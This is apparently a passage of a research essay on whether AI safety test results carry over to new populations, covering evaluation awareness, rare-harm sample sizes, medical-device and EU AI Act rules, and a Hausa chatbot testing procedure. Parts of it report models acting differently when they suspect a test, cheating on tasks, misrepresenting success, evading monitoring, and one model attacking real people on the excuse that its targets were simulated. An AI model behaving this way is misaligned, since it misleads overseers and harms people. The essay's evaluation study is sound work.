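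A developer can also look for environment errors before release by simulating the old model, whose real rates it already knows. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 answers, while its real rate was 56.0. Multiplying that real rate by the ratio of the two models' simulated rates gives a forecast for GPT-5.4 of 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or about 54. This is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. The same correction makes some other forecasts worse, so it needs testing on more releases before anyone relies on it.

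Even a good forecast can go out of date quickly. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one model than between successive models. Some of this variation came from OpenAI changing the models' instructions, but it is still a reason to sample the most recent conversations.

### Whose conversations the forecasts cover

The main study included only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and any use by employees, by ChatGPT Enterprise customers, through the coding product Codex, or through software that connects to the models directly. The source population therefore leaves out conversations with a tool that a hospital builds on an OpenAI model, and conversations in which a patient uploads a test result.

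Behaviour may be quite different in the excluded products. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% included a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% a severe case of evading monitoring. A session can contain many answers, so we can't compare these rates directly with OpenAI's rates per answer.

A random sample also contains few people from small groups. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is in Hausa. A sample of 200,000 would include about 20 Hausa conversations, and even if the new model answered all 20 well, its failure rate in Hausa could be as high as 14%. The developer would have to sample Hausa conversations separately, which it can't do if it has never served Hausa speakers.

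Williams and colleagues did measure what happens when the conversations come from a different population. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. The researchers had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations each, and compared the results with the models' real rates in ChatGPT:

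| | Recent ChatGPT conversations | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the forecast rate | Factor of 1.75 | Factor of 2.44 |
| A forecast of 20 per 100,000, if wrong by that factor | 11 or 35 | 8 or 49 |

Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for outside researchers, who can't see OpenAI's private records. They usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty-related behaviours was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though the difference could be due to chance.

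The study used a random selection of WildChat conversations. Reweighting them to match the topics and languages of current ChatGPT use, as in the transport formulas, might remove some of the extra error. Reweighting couldn't help with kinds of use that barely existed in 2023, such as long agent tasks. Both populations used OpenAI chatbots, so a factor of 2.44 is probably optimistic for a move to rural clinics in Nigeria.

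### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes a test differ from ordinary use and, like the untaken tablets in the TOPCAT trial, can make a result misleading even if the investigators chose the right population.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched its reasoning for signs that it had thought about this while working:

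| | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9 to 100% |
| Reasoned that it was in a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2 to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoned about how others would check or grade it | 0.12% | 0.84 to 76% |

Exam-style questions and similar formatting often made the tests recognisable as tests. In the simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. This strongly supports using real conversations as test material.

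A model's ability to recognise tests matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 99% of test conversations, it will misbehave in 0.01% of them. If it also misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 0.95% of real ones, so the tests will understate the problem by a factor of 95.

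Real models don't follow such a simple rule. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where agents had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

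Other models do behave differently when told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This was a few days' work on one task, chosen because it was likely to show an effect. Still, it suggests that developers can't assume a new version will respond to tests as the old one did.

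Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is a test. In a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. In recreations of the situation reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Its belief in a simulation may therefore have been more an excuse than a cause, and the paper rightly advises against dismissing bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was real.

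The newest models seem to consider almost constantly whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in 96% of the institute's test runs, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct for an error without knowing its direction.

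Deployment simulation avoids most of this problem, but its graders still rely on the model's reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. If a new model's reasoning reveals less about its intentions, its measured rate of dishonesty could fall without any improvement in its behaviour.

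### How many conversations a rare harm requires

A developer needs about 3/*p* random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs at rate *p* (the rule of three). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule and a stricter standard to safety tests. Its main sample sizes are correct, though Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security-testing company that may benefit if customers distrust public benchmarks.

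The stricter standard compares two possible rates. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a harm still occurs in 1 of every 1,000 answers or whether new training has halved the rate. A test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, would find no harm 59% of the time at the old rate and 77% of the time at the new one. A developer who thought the two rates equally likely should, after a clean result, still give the old rate a 44% chance. To shift the odds by a factor of ten, the number of clean answers *n* must satisfy

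[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n* ≤ 0.1

which gives about 4.6/*p*:

| True rate of harm | Answers for a 95% chance of seeing a case | Clean answers to shift the odds tenfold | Chance that 2,100 answers contain no case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | About 46 million | 99.98% |

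The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. It would be ample for detecting a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, but a clean result would provide almost no evidence about one that occurs in 1 of every 100,000. Kaur describes existing tests as three orders of magnitude too small for rare harms. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about right for a set of 520 prompts, which is too small by a factor of almost 900, but the largest set is too small by a factor of about 220.

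Kaur also argues, correctly, that when harm is fairly common, a clean result is stronger evidence for a low failure rate than a single failure is. But it is easy to miss that a single failure can also be evidence for a low rate. With 520 prompts, a developer would expect about five failures at a rate of 1% and two or three at half that rate, so seeing only one favours the lower rate.

Even these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent and resemble real use. Many test sets contain families of similar prompts. If each family has 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, a set of 520 provides only as much information as about 153 independent prompts. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular sets resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' questions. These prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but nobody has published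 a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

Deployment simulation uses realistic conversations, and far more of them, but it too can miss failures that are rare enough. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million, yet a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily. Grading errors make these failures even harder to find. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, a sample of 30 million would yield about 300 false alarms and three real failures. People could check the flagged answers by hand, but they would find the real failures only if the grader had flagged them.

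The audit for unknown kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. With 700,000 real conversations, Williams and colleagues could expect to find any new kind that occurred in at least one answer in 35,000, provided that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten times. Their only evidence that it does is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this behaviour was fairly common and they had already found it.

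A developer can sample fewer conversations by choosing those where the harm is likely to occur. If a dangerous answer occurs only in the 1% of conversations that concern chemistry, sampling only those reduces the number needed from 30 million to 300,000. The developer can then multiply the measured rate by 1% to estimate the rate across all conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions. It fails if the harm also occurs in conversations nobody thought to sample, or if a new ability creates a danger that no old conversation would trigger.

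Skilled attackers can also provide more evidence per attempt than random prompts. Suppose a team can get a dangerous answer from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the team fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a dangerous answer to provide equally strong evidence that a rate of 1 in 1,000 has been halved. The gene test for carbamazepine had the same advantage over a 300-patient study, because it tested for the cause instead of waiting for a rare reaction. But if the team can also get dangerous answers from 90% of safe models, its failure provides no evidence. To find out how often the attack works on each kind of model, a developer must first try it on models already known to be safe or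 unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never publish the results.

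## What medical device and AI law asks about the population tested

Drug companies run bridging studies because a regulator can refuse to approve a drug without one. AI developers face a similar check mainly when they sell a medical device or, in the European Union, a system that the law classes as high-risk.

Suppose a South Korean company has built a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It trained and tested the program on images from four hospitals in Seoul, where it detects 90% of cases. But the program has partly learned to look for chest tubes, so it detects 98% of cases with a tube and only 70% of those without. In Seoul, 70% of patients with a collapsed lung already had a tube when they were X-rayed. In the foreign emergency departments where the company now wants to sell the program, only 20% have one, so it will detect 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 70, or about 76%, of cases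 there. The company doesn't know about this shortcut, and whether it finds out depends partly on where it applies for approval.

### The American rule on foreign data

The FDA can approve a device on foreign clinical data alone under much the same conditions as a drug, including that the data apply to American patients and medical practice. The section containing this rule dates from 1986, 12 years before E5, and was still in force in June 2026, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

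The rule's mention of medical practice is useful because the timing of chest tubes depends on practice, not on Korean patients' lungs. But the rule doesn't define when data are "applicable". The company has to argue that they are, and a reviewer who hasn't considered chest tube timing may accept the argument.

The rule also applies only to class III devices, the highest-risk class, and only when an application relies solely on foreign data. Most AI devices on the American market are in a lower class, and their makers usually need to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The X-ray program would probably take this route, so the FDA's advice on AI devices would matter more to the company than the rule on foreign data.

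### The FDA's draft advice on AI devices

The FDA published that advice as a draft in January 2025, and it was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version will not be binding either.

In the draft, the FDA warns that foreign data can cause problems in training as well as testing, because a model trained on foreign data may be biased if the patients, medical practice or standard of care differ from those in the United States. Drug regulators don't have this concern, because the patients in a trial don't change the molecule. The FDA recommends, as a starting point, that the test data "sufficiently represents" the people who will use the device or be examined with it. It also warns that if the training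 and test data share the same misleading clue, the test may not reveal that the model relies on it. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, which could recognise the hospital, had this problem.

Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient* adds that, under the draft, test data should come from different sites than the training data, and companies should plan their subgroup analyses in advance. Using different sites is good advice, but testing at another hospital in the same country won't reveal a habit shared by the whole country. The Korean company could follow the advice by testing at a fifth hospital in Seoul, where doctors insert chest tubes just as early.

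Testing on American images would expose the drop. With 200 American cases of collapsed lung, the company could measure the detection rate to within about 6 points, enough to distinguish 76% from 90%. But it might not discover the cause, because the FDA suggests reporting results by patient characteristics, geographic site and equipment, which don't include whether the patient has a chest tube. Results by site would also be imprecise. If the 200 cases came equally from five hospitals, each hospital's detection rate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points.

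Two other FDA recommendations address failures that occurred in earlier studies. The agency recommends that companies process test data only as they would in real use. Testing an eye-screening system only on gradable photographs would not meet this standard if clinics often take ungradable ones. It also recommends that companies explain how they established the correct answer for each patient and how uncertain that answer is, which matters for a condition such as sepsis that has several definitions.

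Much of the draft concerns disclosure. The label should describe where the training and test data came from, how many patients they included, how well the device works in important subgroups, and its known limitations. If a hospital in Boston learns that every image came from Seoul, it can test the program on its own patients before relying on it. Disclosure costs much less than a local study, and the cabazitaxel case shows what can happen without it. But disclosure leaves the hospital to decide whether the results apply, and a small hospital may have neither the staff nor the images to find out.

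### Changes planned in advance

After a poor American result, the company would want to retrain the program on American images. A significant change to a device normally needs a new submission to the regulator. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final guidance issued in August 2025, explains how a company can have changes authorised in advance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes the modifications the company will make to an AI device and how it will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those modifications without a new marketing submission.

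This suits AI much better than treating each version as a new product, as long as the plan includes a good test. The company should commit to a minimum result for each important group, not only for the average. It should also collect new test images from time to time, because a company that repeatedly adjusts a model until it passes on the same images may end up with one that does well only on those.

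A plan for changing the model doesn't deal with changes in the patients. It would not have kept EuroSCORE calibrated, for example, unless somebody had also monitored its predictions. The FDA's draft recommends that labels describe monitoring tools when users need them to keep a device safe and effective, but this again leaves some of the monitoring to hospitals.

### Europe's requirement for suitable data

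The EU's AI Act deals more directly with differences between populations. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative, including of the people the company intends to use it on. The data must also reflect the particular "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Companies are also expected to examine their assumptions about what the data represent, and to identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

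These categories cover most of what E5 calls extrinsic factors. For the X-ray program, moving from Seoul to Rotterdam changes the geographical setting, and moving from hospital wards to emergency departments changes the functional setting. But Article 10 doesn't require data from Rotterdam. The company could argue that its Korean images already reflect Dutch emergency care. It would be wrong in this case, but it might believe the argument.

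### What the presumption of conformity proves

Companies have an incentive to use local data anyway. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the requirement about settings in Article 10(4) if the company has "trained and tested" it on data reflecting its intended setting. An authority generally has to accept this presumption unless it can show that the requirement is not met.

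The presumption concerns the data and not how well the system works. Imagine two versions of the X-ray program:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Korean and Dutch | Korean only |
| Test images | Dutch | Dutch |
| Dutch cases detected | 80% | 92% |
| Can the company use the presumption? | Probably | Probably not |

Version 2 is better for Dutch patients, and the company has direct evidence of that, but it doesn't qualify for the presumption of compliance with Article 10(4) because the company didn't train it on Dutch images. Version 1 qualifies, although it misses a fifth of cases. The company would still have to meet the Act's separate requirements on accuracy, and on representative data under Article 10(3), because the presumption doesn't cover them. Version 2 could also comply with Article 10(4) without the presumption, but the company would have to show that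 it does.

The Act also doesn't specify how large a setting is. A company may describe its intended setting as European hospitals even if its data come only from Dutch hospitals and may reflect Romanian ones badly. An assessor should therefore ask which countries and kinds of hospital the data came from, and see the results for each. A bridging study would be more useful than the presumption because it would test whether results from one country's hospitals hold in another's.

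### Later dates and a long exemption

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, the EU's ordinary medical device law still covers AI devices.

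The requirements may also become weaker for devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that companies can skip the overlapping parts. Article 10 of the Act is among the provisions the Commission may limit.

A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The Korean company could sell its program to a Dutch clinic in June 2028 and still be exempt when it sells the same design to a Portuguese clinic with different patients in 2031. If it retrained the program on Portuguese images, that might count as a significant change and bring in all the requirements. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason not to adapt a model to new patients. Systems intended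 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which would limit this problem if public hospitals count as public authorities.

### China's guideline and British reliance on foreign approvals

China has the device rule closest to E5. In a January 2018 guideline on overseas trial data for medical devices, its regulator told companies to consider differences in regulatory requirements, patients and trial conditions, including medical practice. If one of these differences could matter clinically, the company can run a supplementary trial in China to address it and combine the results with its foreign data. As with E5, somebody first has to suspect that a difference matters. For the X-ray program, a study of a few hundred Chinese emergency patients would be enough.

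In May 2024 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published plans to let devices approved in Australia, Canada, the EU or the United States reach the British market with fewer checks. Relying on other regulators avoids repeating their work on whether a company's evidence is complete and honest. It is less suitable for deciding whether results apply to British patients, since an American reviewer considers only whether they apply to Americans. If the Korean company got American approval after testing in American emergency departments, the MHRA would be relying on a conclusion about American patients, rather than Korean or British ones.

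A health service doesn't have to use a device just because it is approved for sale, and the EDITH trial shows that the British health service can still demand its own evidence. But few products will get a trial of that size. Reliance could sensibly also include a short statement from the company on how British patients and practice differ from those in the evidence used for approval, with a small local test if the differences look important.

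The rules therefore require quite different things of the same company:

| Rule | What the company has to provide | Status in late 2026 | Would it expose the drop to 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on foreign data | An argument that the data apply | In force, for class III devices only | Only if a reviewer questions the argument |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Representative test data, and disclosure of sites and subgroup results | Non-binding draft | Yes, if the company tests on American images |
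| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Data suited to the setting, which may or may not be local | Applies to devices from August 2028 | Probably, if the company uses European images |
| China's 2018 guideline | An argument, and a local trial if a difference matters | Guideline issued | Only if someone suspects the difference |
| UK plan of 2024 | An approval from another regulator | Proposal published | Only if the foreign regulator required a suitable test |

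### General-purpose models

A general-purpose chatbot falls outside most of these rules. Device law depends on what a company intends its product for, and a developer that doesn't market its chatbot for diagnosis or treatment is generally not selling a medical device, even if many users ask about chest pain. Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires that data suit the people and places where a system will be used, covers high-risk systems. The Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent requirement. A developer can therefore offer a chatbot in a new language without first showing a regulator that its English safety results apply there.

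The rules do apply when another company builds a medical product on such a model, but that company may know little about how the model was trained. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the FDA's January 2025 draft doesn't directly address the use of other companies' foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many purposes). The FDA (2026) took up the subject on 18 August 2026 in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA's 26 questions in it include ones on AI agents, monitoring after release, and whether to judge such devices by testing their competencies. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI by September 2027. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators discussed new approaches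 at a conference in October 2026.

One idea in the discussion paper is a master file, in which the developer of a foundation model would give the FDA information that device makers could refer to. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. This division of work is sensible because the developer knows how it built the model, while the device maker knows which patients and clinics it wants to serve. But the device maker would need to repeat its local tests when the model changes, so the developer should also have to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available until those tests are done.

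For other uses of general-purpose models, the closest American equivalent is a voluntary AI risk playbook from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which developers can ignore without breaking any rule. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the playbook explicitly mentions external validity, meaning whether evidence extends to the people and settings where a system will be used. NIST recommends that organisations document their assumptions and respond when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. A developer that follows this advice would have to consider Hausa speakers before offering them a chatbot tested in English.

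## A bridging procedure for AI behaviour, and where the comparison fails

The procedure proposed below adapts E5's questions for a developer, hospital or health ministry deciding whether AI test results from one population apply to another. The order of the questions and most of the possible decisions come from E5. The AI versions of the questions, the list of warning signs and the rule for passing a local test are new. No regulator uses these new parts, and nobody has checked whether they lead to better decisions.

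The developer first needs a precise claim. A drug application already names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, whereas "safe in Hausa" could mean almost anything. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every study state the population, task, organisational setting and AI system its findings cover. A usable claim might be that when community health workers in northern Nigeria ask a named version of a chatbot about common illnesses in Hausa, fewer than 1% of its answers contain an error that could seriously harm a patient. The developer can then work through four questions:

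1. Is the source evidence complete by the target population's standards?
2. How sensitive is the behaviour to population differences?
3. What is the smallest local test that would settle the matter?
4. Does the result justify accepting the source evidence, adjusting the system, restricting its use or testing it in full?

### Is the source evidence complete?

The English evidence is complete if it would convince Nigerian clinicians that the claim is true for English speakers. It has to cover the version of the model the developer will release and count the errors those clinicians consider serious. A developer that has only English exam scores doesn't know the model's rate of serious errors in any language. It can supply the missing evidence with an English study, just as a drug company can run a missing kidney study in any region.

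Refusal rates are an incomplete measure, as the small model that could barely write Hausa showed. Lemofouet and colleagues also trained four further versions of that model on Hausa safety examples. All five versions refused all 500 harmful requests, so a developer who measured only those refusals could not have told the versions apart. But they also refused between 10% and 41% of harmless requests.

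### Signs that a behaviour may not carry over

Past failures of AI systems suggest a list of warning signs like the one E5 gives for drugs:

| Sign of sensitivity | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model is much weaker in the new language | Five small models averaged 1.57 out of 2 on health questions in English and −0.03 in Hausa |
| The right answer depends on local facts or usage | A tool in Nairobi misread local abbreviations and flagged an oxygen level that is normal at that altitude |
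| The inputs record what local staff do | Epic's first sepsis model did no better than guessing before doctors had begun to test or treat |
| The source data come from few sites | A pneumonia network's AUROC was 0.931 at its own hospitals and 0.815 elsewhere |
| The system needs good equipment or conditions | In Thai clinics, an eye-screening system rejected a fifth of the photographs |
| Users must interpret the answer | Models given full accounts named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time |
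| People try to defeat the safeguards | One model failed on 64% of jailbreaking requests in Japanese and 26% in English |

As with drugs, the signs matter in combination. A small model that advises the public in Hausa on drug doses has several of them, while a strong model that summarises notes for a doctor who also reads the notes has few.

These signs are only candidates, because researchers noticed most of them after something had gone wrong. Sepsis Watch also relied on hospital records, yet it kept its accuracy in a new health system. Developers could measure how well the signs predict failure by using them to rank languages or hospitals by expected risk before each test, then publishing how often the ranking was right.

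### Correct answers and real outcomes

In the cheapest local test, evaluators ask the model questions in the new language and qualified speakers check the answers. Like a bridging study with a pharmacological endpoint, this test relies on evidence from the original population to link what it measures to what happens to people.

That link can fail. Mukundan and colleagues describe a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to GPT-4 did better than the control group on practice problems, but worse once they lost access. The practice results alone would have suggested that the model helped students learn.

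*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that two sound studies can't always be combined into a sound conclusion. The second study has to start from what the first one measured, with the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period. Suppose one study finds that a chatbot answers 90% of Hausa exam questions correctly, and another finds that nurses in Nairobi act properly on 80% of correct English answers. Multiplying gives 72%, but that isn't a reliable estimate for health workers in Nigeria, because the first study had no users and the second had different ones. If the Nigerian workers act properly on only half of the correct answers, the true figure is 45%.

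Checking answers is therefore enough only if the developer has good reason to think that people in the target population will use them as the source population did. Otherwise the developer needs a test with real users. A trial that follows patients is the most informative, but even the Kenyan trial was too small to settle whether the tool helped. A cheaper option is to give local health workers written cases and record what they decide with the chatbot's help, as the Oxford researchers did with the public. This tests users' decisions but not whether patients recover.

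Hospitals can also run a silent trial, in which a system makes predictions about current patients but the staff treating them don't see the output. McCradden and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that a silent trial can help a hospital choose an alert threshold and check that the system fits its working routines. It can't show how doctors would respond to the predictions. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running one. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that CANAIRI, the international group McCradden and colleagues belong to, is developing guidance.

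### What follows from each result

| Local result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole confidence interval for the failure rate is below the permitted limit, and the link to outcomes is sound | Accept the source evidence and monitor the system in use |
| The failures have a cause the developer can correct | Adjust the system and repeat the test on new cases |
| The failures occur only in certain kinds of use | Block those uses and test the rest |
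| The failure rate is clearly above the limit, with no cause the developer can correct or isolate | Withhold the system, or test it in full as a new product |
| The interval includes the limit | Treat the claim as unresolved and collect more evidence |

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a silent trial, at a children's hospital in Toronto, of a model they had built to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 on new patients, because it flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. These differences looked like a plausible cause, but correcting for them raised the AUROC only to 0.51.

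The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new ones raised the AUROC to about 0.85. After the researchers retrained the model on both sets of patients, it reached 0.91 on a third set. It still wrongly flagged 46% of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with 31% in the original test. A hospital that had stopped at the first plausible difference between the populations would have wrongly attributed the model's lower performance mainly to the patients.

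Adjusting one behaviour can damage another. One version of Lemofouet and colleagues' system refused 41% of harmless requests. Further training cut this to 11%, but the grading model then rated about 95% of the system's refusals of harmful requests as poor Hausa. After any adjustment, the developer should therefore rerun the tests the system had already passed.

A restriction also has to work in practice. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use a system. If a chatbot recommends unsafe drug doses in Hausa, it should decline to recommend doses in that language, because a warning in the manual won't reach most users.

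### Six hundred questions in Hausa

Suppose a developer's chatbot makes serious errors in 0.5% of its English answers, and the health ministry permits 1%. That limit is strict, given that physicians in a study cited by Mukundan and colleagues judged 5 to 13% of four public chatbots' answers to patients' questions to be unsafe. The chatbot is weaker in Hausa, and many questions concern local medicines, so the developer runs a local test. It draws a random sample of 600 questions that health workers ask, and Hausa-speaking clinicians check the answers. They find nine serious errors, a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.8%.

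Given this result, the developer can't rely on the English evidence for Hausa, because the true error rate in Hausa could easily be above 1%. The test hasn't shown that the chatbot breaks the limit either, since nine or more errors would occur about 15% of the time at a true rate of exactly 1%. But at 0.5%, the English rate, they would occur only about four times in 1,000, so the result is strong evidence that the error rate is higher in Hausa than in English.

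The test was also too small. The whole interval would have been below 1% only if the clinicians had found at most one error in 600 answers. A chatbot as accurate in Hausa as in English would make three errors on average and pass only about 20% of the time.

If *L* is the permitted limit and *r* the true rate, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

*n* = [1.96√(*L*(1 − *L*)) + 0.84√(*r*(1 − *r*))]² / (*L* − *r*)²

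With *L* at 1% and *r* at 0.5%, this gives about 2,600. An exact calculation gives slightly smaller numbers when errors are rare:

| True rate of serious errors in Hausa | Questions for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | About 900 |
| 0.5% | About 2,500 |
| 0.8% | About 18,000 |

With 2,500 questions, the chatbot passes if the clinicians find no more than 15 errors. The developer needs about 3,200 questions for a 90% chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.5%. If the questions come in sets of five similar ones, and results within a set have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs 1.4 times as many.

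Another model can't replace the clinicians here. The judge model that Vij and colleagues used made far too many mistakes for a limit of 1%. Suppose a judge catches half of the serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. It would flag 1.2% of answers if the true rate of serious errors were 0.5%, and 1.7% if the true rate were 1.5%. Clinicians' scores cost $9 an answer in the Rwandan study, so at that rate checking 2,500 answers would cost about $22,500.

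If the developer changes nothing, it can't discard the first 600 answers and try again. It would pass with 2,500 answers in total only if the next 1,900 contained at most six errors. Even if the true error rate were 0.5%, the chance of that would be about 16%.

The developer would do better to look at the nine errors. Suppose seven came from the 100 questions about doses. The other 500 answers contain two errors, a rate of 0.4%, but the confidence interval still reaches 1.4%. The 0.4% is also biased low, because the developer chose how to divide the questions after seeing the errors. The developer could block questions about doses and test the rest with about 2,500 new questions, or improve the dosing answers and test everything again.

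The developer should also not combine the results from the two languages. If there were 50 errors in 10,000 English answers, the combined rate would be 59 in 10,600, or 0.56%. That appears well within the limit only because 94% of the answers are in English. The first Japanese label for abemaciclib hid a local risk in the same way.

### The Validity Case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a broader procedure, the Validity Case, in which an institution must justify each claim it uses to make decisions about people. The institution has to explain what the claim means, what could undermine it, why the evidence applies to those people, how far anyone may rely on the claim, who will answer challenges to it, and when that reliance must change.

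The main example is an employer whose model predicts how long employees will stay. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject low-scoring applicants automatically. The prediction may be accurate for past employees, but people also leave because of bad working conditions. An assessor would make the employer withdraw the claim about diligence. The assessor would also block automatic rejection until the employer had evidence about all applicants, not just those it had hired.

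A bridging procedure would miss the first problem, because it assumes that a claim is sound in the source population and tests whether it also holds in the target population. If the score never measured diligence anywhere, a local study might only confirm that the score predicts retention equally well in both places. The Validity Case is therefore a better starting point when a system judges people's character or potential.

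Mukundan and colleagues' approach is less help in deciding how much evidence is enough. It rejects a universal accuracy threshold and leaves the standard to an assessor, who should set it before testing where possible. Its rules would class the Hausa result as insufficient evidence, and the developer would have to get more, narrow the use or wait, but the rules wouldn't specify a test of 2,500 questions. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether different assessors would reach consistent decisions. The two approaches fit together well because a bridging study can supply the evidence for the part of the case about why results apply to these people.

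### Repeated local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, would drop general approval altogether. They want each hospital to test a model on its own past patients, run it without using its output in care, tune it on the results and keep testing it after it goes into use. They argue that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining, because patients and care differ so much.

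Their case is strong for models that depend on local routines, as the sepsis results show. *From bedside to bench* agrees with Van Calster and colleagues that validation is never finished. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* suggests that hospitals use broadly trained products but check them locally, adjust thresholds where necessary and monitor the results. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports little direct evidence about how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

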